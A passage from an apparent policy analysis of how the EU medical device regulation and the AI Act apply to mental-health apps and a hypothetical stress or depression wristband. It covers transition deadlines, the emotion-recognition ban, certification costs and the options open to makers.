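The uncertainty also affects older devices. The European Commission (2025) restates the 2027 and 2028 end dates in its proposal. A&O Shearman mentions additional relief for older "orphan" devices, meant for conditions that affect no more than 12,000 people in the EU each year, which excludes depression.

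For some apps, the reform may matter more than the extension. If a lenient version of the new Rule 11 applied before the end of 2028, a self-declared headache diary could return to class I just before it needed its first certificate. Its maker therefore has good reason to keep its application open but proceed slowly, and to delay the clinical study until Parliament and the Council agree on the wording. Makers of depression apps don't have this reason to wait, because their software stays in class IIa or higher under every reading of the proposal.

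### Did the extensions help patients?

One argument for the extensions is that patients can be harmed when a device becomes unavailable. If the only catheter that fits a small child is taken off the market for lack of paperwork, that child is less safe. In 2023, many certificates were also missing through no fault of the manufacturers. A company with a complete file could wait more than a year for a notified body to review it, and under the old deadlines it would have lost its market because of the delay.

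Critics can answer that manufacturers partly caused the queue. The MDR had been law for almost six years when the legislators extended the transition, and they acknowledged in the recitals that many companies were not prepared. Companies that had paid for early certification then had to compete with companies that had not. Each extension also makes the next deadline less credible. A manager who saw the dates move in 2019, 2020 and 2023 could reasonably have decided to spend the certification budget on something else.

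The 2023 extension dealt with some of this. The 2020 postponement had been unconditional, so a company that did nothing got the same extra year as one that worked hard. The new rules required companies to apply to a notified body and sign a contract with it by fixed dates in 2024, or lose their place on the market. This replaced one distant deadline with an early one that a company could meet by its own effort and a later one that also depended on the notified body. The design was better, but it did not test the quality of the application.

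Nobody has shown how many shortages the extensions prevented. That would require knowing which makers would have rushed to get certificates without them, which would have withdrawn their products, and whether hospitals could have found substitutes. The A&O Shearman lawyers conclude only that the extra time was not enough to solve the remaining problems, and the Commission's decision to propose a broader reform suggests the same.

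The argument from shortages is much weaker for mental health software. Someone who can no longer download a depression-scoring app can fill in the PHQ-9 on paper or see a doctor. Withdrawing a therapy app overnight could hurt people in the middle of treatment, but a newer rule addresses that risk more directly. Since January 2025, a manufacturer must give six months' notice before interrupting or stopping the supply of a device if it can foresee that this could seriously harm patients. A similar rule, combined with a shorter transition for software, would have protected users with fewer drawbacks.

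Users of the old apps bear some of the disadvantages of the transition. A self-declared depression app can stay on sale until the end of 2028, more than seven years after the MDR began to apply, without anyone outside the company having checked whether its scores are right. Because the transition rules don't allow significant changes, a maker that finds a better model must either leave the weaker one in use or give up the old app's protection, unless it already has a certificate for the successor.

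The transition also disadvantages newcomers. The wristband's maker joins the same queue as the makers of thousands of older devices, but unlike them it cannot earn money from its device while it waits. The pressure on notified bodies will be greatest as the two end dates approach, when makers who applied in 2024 need their certificates. If many applications are still open in late 2027, the industry will have a strong case for another extension, and the companies that finished on time will again have paid for certificates that their competitors could do without.

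## What the AI Act adds

A maker whose software uses artificial intelligence must also comply with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes extensive duties on others, which it classes as high-risk. Medical software can be high-risk because a notified body must assess it, and software that infers emotions can be high-risk even if it is not medical. The wristband may be high-risk on both grounds.

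The Act covers only AI systems, which are roughly systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. An app that adds up ten questionnaire answers is therefore not an AI system, even if it is a class IIb medical device. The wristband's detector is an AI system because its maker trained a model on data.

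### When a medical device is high-risk AI

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an independent body. The MDR is one of the listed laws, so whether medical software is high-risk depends on its MDR class. AI software in class IIa or above is high-risk, and class I software is not, at least under this article.

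The MDR and the AI Act classify risk differently. An AI app in class IIa, the second-lowest MDR class, is still high-risk under the AI Act. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) points out that the AI Act does not change a device's MDR class.

This makes the boundary between classes I and IIa even more important. If the Commission's proposed Rule 11 moved the hypothetical headache diary to class I, its maker would no longer need a notified body or have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. The same test applies to Annex XVI products, so a class III concentration headset that uses AI to adjust its current is high-risk even though nobody claims that it treats anything.

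If AI is only one part of a device, the maker must determine whether that part is a safety component. Parliament and the Council narrowed this term in 2026 to exclude AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI feature that picks music for a breathing exercise is therefore not a safety component, but one that decides when to show a crisis line almost certainly is.

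### The duties and how they fit into one assessment

The main duties for high-risk AI overlap with the MDR to different degrees.

| Duty in the AI Act | What the maker must do | Compared with the MDR |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety | Partly new: discrimination enters the risk file |
| Data quality (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and look for bias | Largely new: the MDR concentrates on clinical evidence |
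| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Have the system record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Largely new |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it | Partly new: the MDR covers usability and warnings |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | State the accuracy in the instructions and protect the system against manipulation | Mostly familiar |

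The data duty addresses a known weakness of mental-state inference, which is that a model may work poorly for people unlike those it was trained on. A maker that trained its model mainly on young Dutch women would have to explain why the model suits a 60-year-old man in Portugal. To check whether the pulse sensor fails on darker skin, the maker may need data on ethnic origin, which EU data protection law normally restricts. Article 4a, added in 2026, permits the maker to use this data if other data would not be enough, and if the maker limits access and deletes the data afterwards.

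Human oversight is harder to arrange for a consumer product. Only the wearer can oversee a depression detector at home, and depression may impair the wearer's judgment. The maker can explain the limits of a result and make the result easy to ignore, but this is weaker oversight than a professional's review.

In June 2025, the MDCG and the Artificial Intelligence Board, a group of member-state representatives that advises on the AI Act, published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025). Under this guidance, makers apply both laws together and can add the AI duties to their existing quality management system, keep a single technical file and sign a single declaration of conformity. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the MDR assessment. OpenRegulatory adds that both sets of requirements must still be fully covered, so combining the files avoids repetition, but makers still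 have to do the new work. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* says the rules for medical AI have become significantly more complex.

Article 43(3) of the Act requires the single assessment. Under its 2026 wording, an MDR notified body may assess the AI requirements if the authorities have already checked its independence and expertise. The body must also apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This reduces the risk that makers will have a certified quality system but no one to assess their AI.

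The Act also spares device makers some double reporting. Under Article 73, they report serious incidents under the AI Act only if these breach obligations that protect fundamental rights, and report the rest under the MDR. For software that keeps learning after sale, Article 43(4) allows changes without a new assessment if the maker planned and documented them at the first one. This resembles the American change control plan, but the MDR has no similar rule yet, so a retrained detector may still need the notified body's approval.

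### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. EU data protection law also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's identification. The AI Act omits that condition, so pulse and skin conductance qualify even if they could not identify the wearer.

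Mood apps that analyse only what someone writes, such as diary entries, fall outside the definition. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, the Commission's guidelines exclude systems that infer emotions from written text. The law firm Freshfields lists typing style among the biometric inputs, so an app that analyses how hesitantly someone types falls inside the definition. An app that judges a speaker's tone does too, but one that analyses only a transcript presumably does not.

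The distinction is a poor guide to how intrusive an app is, since a diary can reveal far more about a person than their pulse. The rest of the Act still applies to the text app. A chatbot that uses AI to score depression from a conversation is high-risk if its MDR class requires assessment by a notified body. Its maker must also ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

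Stress is hard to classify as an emotion or a physical state. Recital 18 gives happiness, sadness and anger as examples of emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The wristband's maker could argue that its band measures bodily strain. Evidence that consumer stress scores barely follow what people feel supports that argument, but claim A, "helps you notice stress and relax", weakens it, because most buyers will take stress to mean a feeling. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices treat general monitoring of stress at work as forbidden, which implies that stress can count as an emotion.

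Depression is an illness, not an emotion, but the guidelines also give software that detects it at work as an example of a banned system. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could take a narrower view. A careful maker would assume that claim A and claim B ("detects signs of depression") both involve emotion recognition.

### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025. The ban covers selling a system for this purpose as well as using it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban was not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that workers and students are in particularly vulnerable positions. An employee can hardly refuse a sensor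 that their employer recommends. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

The ban has an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. Other permitted emotion recognition is high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Under Article 6(3), a listed system can sometimes be exempt from high-risk status if its maker shows that it poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. Scoring an individual's stress from personal data is profiling, so the wristband is unlikely to qualify for this exemption.

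Article 50(3) requires deployers of an emotion recognition system to tell people that the system is operating on them. A deployer is anyone who uses the system other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

### A wristband bought by a consumer

Somebody who buys the wristband for their own use may wear it under any of the three claims, even at work. They are not a deployer, and since only they see the result, there is nobody else to inform. A psychotherapist who gives the wristband to clients is a deployer and has to tell them how it works.

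Under claim A, the band is outside the MDR, but it is high-risk AI if stress counts as an emotion. In that case, the maker would have to meet the AI Act's duties on data, logging, oversight and accuracy, and enter the system in an EU database. The maker could assess the band itself only if harmonised standards covered the requirements and it followed them in full. Otherwise it would need a notified body under the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, includes a separate designation code for bodies that assess emotion recognition systems.

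A relaxation gadget that does not need a notified body under device law could still need one under the AI Act. Makers of well-being products may miss this if they stop checking once they find that the MDR does not apply.

Under claim B, both grounds for high-risk status apply. The 2026 amendment requires a system that is covered by the MDR and also on the Annex III list to go through the MDR assessment procedure. The maker of the depression detector therefore deals with one notified body, which also examines the AI.

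### The same wristband from an employer

Suppose a logistics company gives the wristband to its 200 drivers and receives a weekly stress score for each. Under claim A, Article 5 prohibits this kind of monitoring. Calling it a health programme does not exempt it, because the Commission's guidelines exclude general well-being from the medical exception. This prohibition would not apply to detecting whether the drivers were tired, because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. Some makers may be tempted to rename a stress score a fatigue score, but the two would need different evidence.

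The position is less clear if the company gives the bands away and never sees any data. The wording of the ban does not depend on who receives the result, but the guidelines allow emotion recognition for a worker's personal training if the results do not reach the personnel department and have no effect on the job. By analogy, a private gift seems defensible if wearing the band is voluntary and the maker sends the company nothing.

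### Does the exception reward medical claims?

Read literally, Article 5 gives makers a reason to claim a medical purpose. It forbids a band that detects stress in employees but could allow one that detects depression "for medical reasons", although a depression score can damage a career far more.

The Commission's guidelines remove most of this incentive. They interpret the exception narrowly, limit therapeutic uses to CE-marked medical devices, and state that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work remains prohibited. Under this interpretation, the company could not avoid the ban by replacing the band sold under claim A with a certified band sold under claim B. A worker with diagnosed depression could still use a certified app with claim C ("treats depression and adapts the therapy to what it detects") during working hours as part of treatment.

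The guidelines may go too far. An occupational physician who offers a certified test to a worker who asks for help seems to have a medical reason in the ordinary sense, and the Court of Justice might agree. The reason for the particular use is a better criterion than the label on the product. It would allow the physician's offer but still forbid the company from screening 200 healthy drivers with the same device. Making an honest medical claim is also expensive, and a company that makes one without evidence or a certificate already breaks the MDR.

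### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for medical devices. Because standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities, Parliament and the Council postponed the duties through Regulation 2026/1744, commonly called the digital omnibus on AI. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

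| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people about emotion recognition; duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Systems on sale before August 2026 that generate text, images or sound must mark their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including emotion recognition |
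| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices that need a notified body |

The omnibus did not postpone the ban or the duty to inform people. It also has no rule on which date applies to a product that is high-risk on both grounds. For claim B, the maker should plan for December 2027, because the later date for medical devices does not clearly override the earlier one for emotion recognition.

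A maker that lawfully sells the first unit of a product model before the high-risk duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. It could therefore launch a stress tracker in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years by leaving the detection algorithm unchanged. Like the MDR's treatment of older devices, this gives makers a reason not to improve their products. The exemption does not apply to the workplace ban.

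### Moving medical devices out of the direct regime

The MDR is in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists the laws whose products must meet the high-risk duties directly. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the December 2025 proposal to reform the MDR, would move medical devices to Section B, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and legislators instead add its requirements to the law for that sector.

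The digital omnibus could have made this change earlier, but Parliament and the Council moved only machinery. MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026) reported in May that medical technology would stay under the high-risk requirements and that the association would continue to argue for a sector-specific approach in the MDR revision.

Supporters of the move reasonably complain about duplication, since device law already requires much of the same risk and quality management. A second law adds more guidance to reconcile and more work for notified bodies. A maker with one product would spend much of its compliance effort showing that its existing procedures also satisfy differently worded articles.

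Opponents of taking medical devices out of the AI Act argue that its duties cover things device law leaves vague. In the recitals to the omnibus, Parliament and the Council name bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and lack of transparency as AI-specific risks, and say the Act complements product laws without duplicating them. In September 2026, the TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against a "Sektor-Exit", in which medical devices would leave the AI Act under cover of the MDR reform.

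The Commission must write the AI requirements into the machinery rules, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Moving medical devices would do much less harm if an equivalent obligation and deadline applied to them. Otherwise, the duties on training data and logging could disappear for years while the Commission prepared replacements.

A narrower remedy is the new Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI duties can be limited because a product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission could then relax the duplicated parts of risk and quality management for device makers and keep the rules on data. This addresses the complaint about duplication more precisely than moving the whole sector, provided the Commission meets its deadline.

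The move to Section B could free some mental-state software from the Act's ban on emotion recognition and its duty to inform people. Under Article 2(2), only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to Section B products that are high-risk because they need a notified body, and those two are not among them. Read literally, this would let an employer use a certified depression detector that the ban now covers. The legislators probably do not intend this, and a court might hold that a system also listed in Annex III stays under the full Act. A stress tracker without a medical purpose would remain under the Act in any case. Unless the final text deals with products that fall under both Section B and Annex III, the move could therefore give makers a stronger reason to claim a medical purpose than the exception in Article 5 does.

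Neither Parliament's public health committee nor the Council appears to have rejected the idea. The committee changed little in the Commission's proposal, so it may well have kept the clause. The TÜV-Verband has complained that the health ministers' position weakens the AI requirements, which suggests that the ministers also accepted some relaxation. The MDR remains in Section A until Parliament and the Council adopt a final text.

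## Why low-cost consumer devices struggle

Under claim B, "detects signs of depression", the wristband's maker has to pay for a clinical study, a notified body and eventually compliance with the AI Act's extra duties, and recover these costs from a product that sells for 60 euros. Most of the costs stay the same however many wristbands it sells. They add little to the cost of each wristband if the company sells half a million, but it may never recover them if it sells only a few thousand.

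### The cost per wristband

The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a staff paper published with the proposal to reform the MDR, estimates that notified bodies charge a company with fewer than ten employees about 56,000 euros for a class IIa device or a non-implanted class IIb device. That includes 20,000 euros for the audit and 36,000 for the review of one technical file. The estimate for a company with 10 to 49 employees is about 86,000 euros.

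Other figures are similar. OpenRegulatory puts the typical price for a start-up's first device at 30,000 to 50,000 euros. NSAI (2025), an Irish notified body, charges 3,250 euros a day to review a technical file, with a minimum of 19,500 euros and a maximum of 75,000. Applications and audits cost extra.

Manufacturers spend more on staff time than on the notified body's fee. MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024) covers 138 device manufacturers. They paid notified bodies an average of 72,000 euros for a quality-system certificate covering one or two devices. Staff time for a quality-system certificate cost them 490,525 euros on average, and keeping one class IIa device compliant cost another 82,495 euros a year. Over five years, these costs total 975,000 euros.

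The table divides these sums by three sales figures. The last row adds the cost of a study of 2,800 people, the number needed to measure claim B's sensitivity among ordinary buyers, at an invented 150 euros per person.

| Fixed cost | Total | Per band, 5,000 sold | Per band, 50,000 sold | Per band, 500,000 sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body, fewer than ten employees | €56,000 | €11.20 | €1.12 | €0.11 |
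| Notified body, 10 to 49 employees | €86,000 | €17.20 | €1.72 | €0.17 |
| Fee, staff time and five years of upkeep | €975,000 | €195.00 | €19.50 | €1.95 |
| The same, plus the clinical study | €1,395,000 | €279.00 | €27.90 | €2.79 |

The figures in the last two rows are rough estimates. MedTech Europe's averages cover all kinds of devices, and it warns that staff hours may overlap with other work, so a six-person software company would probably spend less. However, many respondents left salaries out of the upkeep figure, so it may be too low.

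The maker also keeps only part of the 60 euros. If sales tax takes 10 euros, the shop takes 15, and parts, assembly and shipping cost 20, the maker has 15 euros left per band. At 5,000 bands it earns 75,000 euros, enough to pay the notified body and little else. It would have to sell 65,000 bands to cover the 975,000 euros, and 93,000 to pay for the study as well. A hospital monitor in the same class has similar fixed costs, but if it sells for 6,000 euros, its maker can add 195 euros to the price without losing many customers.

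Industry estimates of the cost of certification vary widely, partly because people count different things. In interviews for *Navigating Medical Device Certification*, one consultant put the minimum at 20,000 pounds, while one innovator guessed 300,000 to 500,000 and called that "probably still conservative".

The Commission proposes to halve notified bodies' fees for the smallest companies and cut them by a quarter for small ones. The smallest would save 28,000 euros, or 5.60 euros per band if spread over 5,000 bands. That is about 3% of the five-year total, so the proposed cuts in audits, reports and evidence would matter more to a maker of cheap devices.

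### What small companies report

In MedTech Europe's survey, 58% of small and medium-sized device makers now prefer to launch new products in the EU first, down from 77% before the MDR. Among large ones, the share fell from 72% to 39%, and 44% now choose the United States. Of the smaller companies, 91% have difficulty finding qualified regulatory staff. The respondents belong to an industry that wants lighter rules, and 93% had already moved at least some products to the MDR, so the survey mostly misses companies that gave up early.

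Svempe (2026), in *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, looked at software makers specifically. Of the 691 addresses contacted, 35 companies replied, and 31 of those were small or medium-sized. The results were:

- 31 companies reported a significant or severe impact from additional costs;
- 6 of the 26 that had planned a new product had cancelled a launch;
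- 8 of the 23 that had ever had more than one product had dropped one;
- 6 had left the EU market, or were leaving it, with a product they still sold elsewhere;
- 10 were at least considering closing down.

The response rate was about 5%, so companies with a grievance may be overrepresented. But Svempe took the addresses from Eudamed, so the survey could not reach companies that looked at the rules and never registered a device, such as a wristband maker discouraged by them. The true effect could be smaller or larger than the survey suggests.

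The answers about customers matter most for the wristband. Only eight of the 35 companies thought CE certification worthwhile when the buyers are individual consumers, compared with 21 to 24 when the buyers are doctors, institutions, governments or insurers. A hospital may refuse to buy an uncertified device, but a shopper comparing two similar bands will probably take the cheaper one. The maker of a consumer product therefore pays the full cost of certification for little commercial benefit.

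Svempe's earlier review, *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* (2024), cites an industry survey in which 70% of respondents named increased costs as their greatest challenge. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that queues at notified bodies led some manufacturers to withdraw low-margin products, which favours larger firms. *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices* (Muylle, Van Scharen and colleagues, 2024) reports that some makers of software for doctors took products off the EU market after considering the return on investment.

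Nobody knows how many products the MDR has removed from the market. In its evaluation of the regulation, the European Commission concluded that it could not yet credibly estimate the MDR's own effect on availability, because there is no reliable count of the devices sold before the MDR. Manufacturers must give notice of supply interruptions that could cause serious harm, and by the time of the evaluation they had given 40 such notices, about a third of them for devices without an alternative. These notices would rarely cover a stress or depression wristband, since few patients would come to serious harm without one.

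### Sensors and phones that keep changing

Medical software on a cheap wearable often depends on hardware that the software's developer does not control. The manufacturer of a consumer watch does not promise that its pulse readings are good enough to detect an illness. It can also use a different sensor in a new model, or change how the watch processes the signal in an update, without telling the developers whose apps use the data.

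MDCG 2023-4, *Medical Device Software (MDSW)*, covers software that needs a sensor or other hardware to achieve its medical purpose. If the hardware is a medical device or an accessory to one, the software maker may rely on the hardware's compliance with the MDR. The maker must still show that the software works safely with every variant of the hardware, and agree with the hardware company on how they will tell each other about changes and incidents.

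If the sensor is part of an ordinary consumer product, the software maker has no such compliance to rely on. The maker is then responsible for the safety, performance and reproducibility of the hardware in combination with its software. It must describe the hardware in its technical file, include it in the risk management plan and provide clinical evidence for every configuration it supports. After launch it must keep monitoring the hardware and build in checks that it works properly. An app that supports four watches on two phone systems, each in three versions, has 24 configurations. The maker can argue that some of them are equivalent, but must support this with data.

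These duties are heavy for a small developer but reasonable, because false reassurance does the same harm whether the sensor or the software caused it. They can also be met. The Belgian company FibriCheck sells a CE-marked app that detects irregular heartbeats with an ordinary phone's camera. It had an advantage over the wristband's maker because it could compare its results with an electrocardiogram, while depression has no equally clear reference test.

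The Johner Institute criticises the guidance for its unclear scope. The title suggests that it covers every combination of medical software and hardware. The institute advises readers in a hurry to consider ignoring the document, but a developer who does so would still have to show under Annex I of the MDR that the product works on the devices people use it with.

The maker of the hypothetical wristband builds both the band and the app, so it could certify them together. It could also certify only the app and leave the band as a consumer product, but the app's technical file would then have to cover the band. Because the maker builds the hardware, it at least knows about changes in advance. If the supplier of its pulse sensor stops making the part after two years, the maker can test a replacement before shipping it. At 60 euros a band, though, it buys cheap parts in small quantities and has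 little power to demand a long supply guarantee.

Phones are harder for the maker to control. Apple and Google release a major new version of their operating systems every year, and some phones restrict background apps to save battery, which can interrupt an overnight recording. The maker has to test each new version, ideally before its public release, and can limit this testing by supporting only a few recent phone models. But people who buy a 60-euro band are probably more likely than others to own an old or cheap phone.

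### What app stores have to do

Medical apps usually reach users through a store run by Apple or Google. *Guidance on Safe Making Available of MDSW Apps on Online Platforms* (MDCG 2025-4) sets out two possible roles for such a store.

An app store that only connects developers with users is an intermediary under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It has no general duty to monitor what developers upload. It must give people a way to report illegal content, decide promptly on those reports, and obey orders from authorities to remove an app. It must also use its best efforts to check that developers have supplied the required information, and carry out random checks in official databases. The Commission designated the Apple and Google stores as very large platforms in 2023, so each year they must also assess the risk that their services spread illegal content.

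A store that takes over ownership of an app, or another right in it, and supplies it to users is a distributor. If the developer is outside the EU and the store is inside it, the store is an importer. According to Osborne Clarke, such a store must, among other things, check the CE marking, device identifier and instructions before anyone downloads the app. The MDCG does not define "other right", and the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran says only that platforms can be distributors or importers "in certain circumstances". Since developers usually license their apps directly to users, the large stores have a good argument that they are intermediaries.

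The MDCG says a medical app's store page should show the maker's name and registration number, the intended purpose, important warnings, the device identifier and a link to the instructions. It also recommends a category for medical devices separate from health and lifestyle apps. This would improve on what Woodward and colleagues found in 2019, when neither large store had a category for mental health apps. Apple and Google had also named the meditation app Calm app of the year and editor's choice, although no clinical trial supported it.

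However, the developer chooses the category. If the wristband's maker lists its app under lifestyle and promises in the description to "catch depression early", the app can stay there until somebody reports it. The recommended category would help careful buyers find certified apps but would do little to identify uncertified ones.

### What makers do instead

Most makers of consumer wearables avoid the problem by making no medical claim. Garmin sells the stress score on its watches as wellness information, so it did not need clinical evidence before showing the score to millions of people. Among Dutch students, the score barely tracked the stress they reported. Claim A would let the wristband's maker take the same approach. It is by far the cheapest option, but a disclaimer alone would not keep the wristband outside the regulation if the advertising made medical claims.

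A company can also certify just one module of a product. The Apple Watch is a consumer product, but its app that records an electrocardiogram and detects atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, has a CE marking as medical software. Apple can spread the cost of certification over many millions of watches. The wristband's maker could likewise certify a paid depression module and offer it alongside a free stress tracker, but only the module's buyers would then cover the cost.

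Building on a certified sensor saves some of the work. Roche's diabetes app mySugr, for example, can take readings from the company's Accu-Chek blood sugar meters, which are themselves medical devices. Certified sensors for mental-state software exist but are expensive. Empatica's E4 wristband, which measured pulse and skin conductance and was a class IIa device under the old directive, cost well over 1,000 euros.

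Some makers look for a payer other than the consumer. In Germany, doctors can prescribe approved health apps, known as DiGA, and the statutory insurers pay for them. The maker applies to the federal medicines agency, BfArM, with a CE-marked device and evidence that it improves patients' care. If that evidence is incomplete, the app can enter the scheme provisionally, normally for a year, while the maker completes a study. The Hamburg company GAIA got its depression programme deprexis into the scheme in 2021 at just under 300 euros for 90 days, about five times the price of the hypothetical wristband. GAIA had published its first randomised trial of the programme more than ten years earlier.

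A consultant interviewed for *Navigating Medical Device Certification* estimated that developing such an app takes "at least three million euros". At 200 euros per prescription, the maker would need 15,000 prescriptions to recover that. Companies with an app in the scheme can still fail. The Hamburg company aidhere filed for insolvency in 2023 after an arbitration board sharply cut the price of its obesity app.

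The German scheme also excludes class III devices. A device that makes claim C ("treats depression and adapts the therapy to what it detects") could therefore enter the scheme if a specialist chooses the therapy, but not if the device adapts it without one.

The last option is to leave the market or discontinue the product. Woebot, one of the best-known mental health chatbots, shut down its app in June 2025. Its founder mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which suggests that moving to the United States may not solve the problem for this kind of product.

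For a company that expects to sell 5,000 bands, only claim A makes financial sense. At 50,000 bands, a certified module might pay for itself if buyers accept a higher price. A start-up could afford claim C only with money from investors or a payer such as the German insurers.

### The laws that protect a buyer under claim A

Several other laws apply if the maker stays with claim A, "helps you notice stress and relax". The General Product Safety Regulation, in force for consumer products since December 2024, requires the maker to sell only safe products, analyse their risks, keep documentation and report serious accidents. Its recitals mention risks to mental health from connected products, so an authority could act against a band that made its wearers much more anxious, as the MoodWings device did with drivers in a simulator. But a stress score that is wrong but harms nobody is safe under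 the regulation. It is less clear how the regulation applies to an app sold without hardware.

EU consumer law prohibits misleading advertising and bans outright any false claim that a product can cure an illness. A court or authority may require a company to prove a factual claim such as "95% accurate". A claim such as "helps you notice stress" is harder to act against, because almost any reminder to think about stress might do that. In the United States, the company behind the brain-training programme Lumosity paid 2 million dollars in 2016 to settle charges that it had advertised benefits without adequate evidence. The settlement came after years of sales, whereas the MDR requires evidence before the first sale.

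Stress scores are probably health data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so the maker usually needs explicit consent and has to let wearers see and delete what it stores. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and a wearer could argue that a wrong stress score breaks that rule. The maker would probably reply that the score is only an estimate and is labelled as one.

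Claim A also has compliance costs, which will rise under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act already requires makers of connected products to report exploited flaws. From December 2027, they must also design their products securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act lists health-monitoring wearables outside the MDR as "important products", so their makers will need an independent assessment unless they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards or an equivalent.

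None of these four laws requires the maker to show that the wristband detects stress before selling it. The AI Act's duty to state a system's accuracy comes closest, but it applies to the band only if stress counts as an emotion, and not before December 2027. A buyer today has to take the score on trust. The CE marking doesn't show that the score is accurate, because a Bluetooth wristband carries it under the EU's rules on radio equipment.

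### How often authorities act

Medical claims without visible evidence are common in app stores. In 2019 an Australian-led team analysed the store descriptions of 73 leading apps for depression, anxiety, self-harm, substance use and schizophrenia. In 64% of them, the developers claimed the app could diagnose a condition or improve symptoms, mood or self-management. Only one description cited published research, and none mentioned certification.

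The study did not assess which of these apps legally needed a CE marking. Doing so would be difficult, because someone would have to judge each app's intended purpose from its sales text, and some claims, such as better mood, are about well-being. The study also predates the MDR. It shows that the practice was widespread, but not how many developers were breaking device law.

There appears to be no EU-wide count of how often authorities remove uncertified health apps. National authorities have thousands of device companies to supervise and no register of products outside the MDR, so they depend heavily on complaints. Eudamed's market surveillance module may eventually make a count possible.

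Competitors sometimes act where authorities have not. In February 2024, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled in a competitor's lawsuit that an app for remotely diagnosing skin conditions belonged in class IIa, not class I as its maker had declared. But consumers rarely hire a lawyer over a useless 60-euro stress tracker.

The most relevant public action against a wristband was in the United States. In July 2025 the FDA warned its maker, Whoop, that the wristband's blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device, even though Whoop called it a wellness feature. The FDA loosened its guidance on such wearables in January 2026.

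### Useful tools kept out, or untested tools let in

Critics of the MDR argue that it keeps useful, inexpensive tools away from people who cannot get or afford care. This argument is convincing for a therapy app with a fixed set of established exercises. The app's mistakes would usually do little harm, other researchers have already tested the method, and spending the 975,000 euros would add little safety. The argument is much less convincing for the depression detector, because published wearable models are too inaccurate among ordinary users to rely on, and a cheaper certificate would not change that.

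Critics of the well-being label argue that it lets untested tools through. Svempe warns that many wellness products lack evidence, that their developers often worked without health professionals, and that some of the products have reportedly contributed to suicidal behaviour. Svempe sees avoiding certification as a business decision, and the survey answers about individual buyers support this view. But most meditation apps never had a medical purpose, so their makers did not drop one to avoid certification. The survey also did not include makers of wellness products, and nobody has counted how many would have sought a cheaper certificate.

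The two criticisms are compatible, because high certification costs rarely take a wristband off the market. Instead, the maker drops claim B and sells the same band under claim A. The company then no longer has to test it, and a person with depression may still buy it hoping for an answer the maker chose not to promise. The second criticism is therefore stronger for products that report a mental state, while the first is stronger for simple therapy software.

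Svempe proposes adding rules for health-related products to the General Product Safety Regulation. Makers would have to involve experts in developing the content and give users easily accessible information to support their claims. The second requirement is more useful, because an app designed with an expert's help may still not work. For example, the maker of a stress-tracking band might have to compare its scores with 100 wearers' answers to questions about their stress over several weeks, then publish the result. At an illustrative 150 euros a person, this would cost 15,000 euros, or 3 euros a band spread over 5,000 bands.

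Such a duty should not come with a badge. Woodward and colleagues found that the British health service's digital library listed Calm Harm, an app meant to prevent self-harm, without any clinical trial. The library had given the app no badge, but people could easily take the listing as approval. A published figure, such as how often the band's score agreed with what wearers felt, would be harder to misread.
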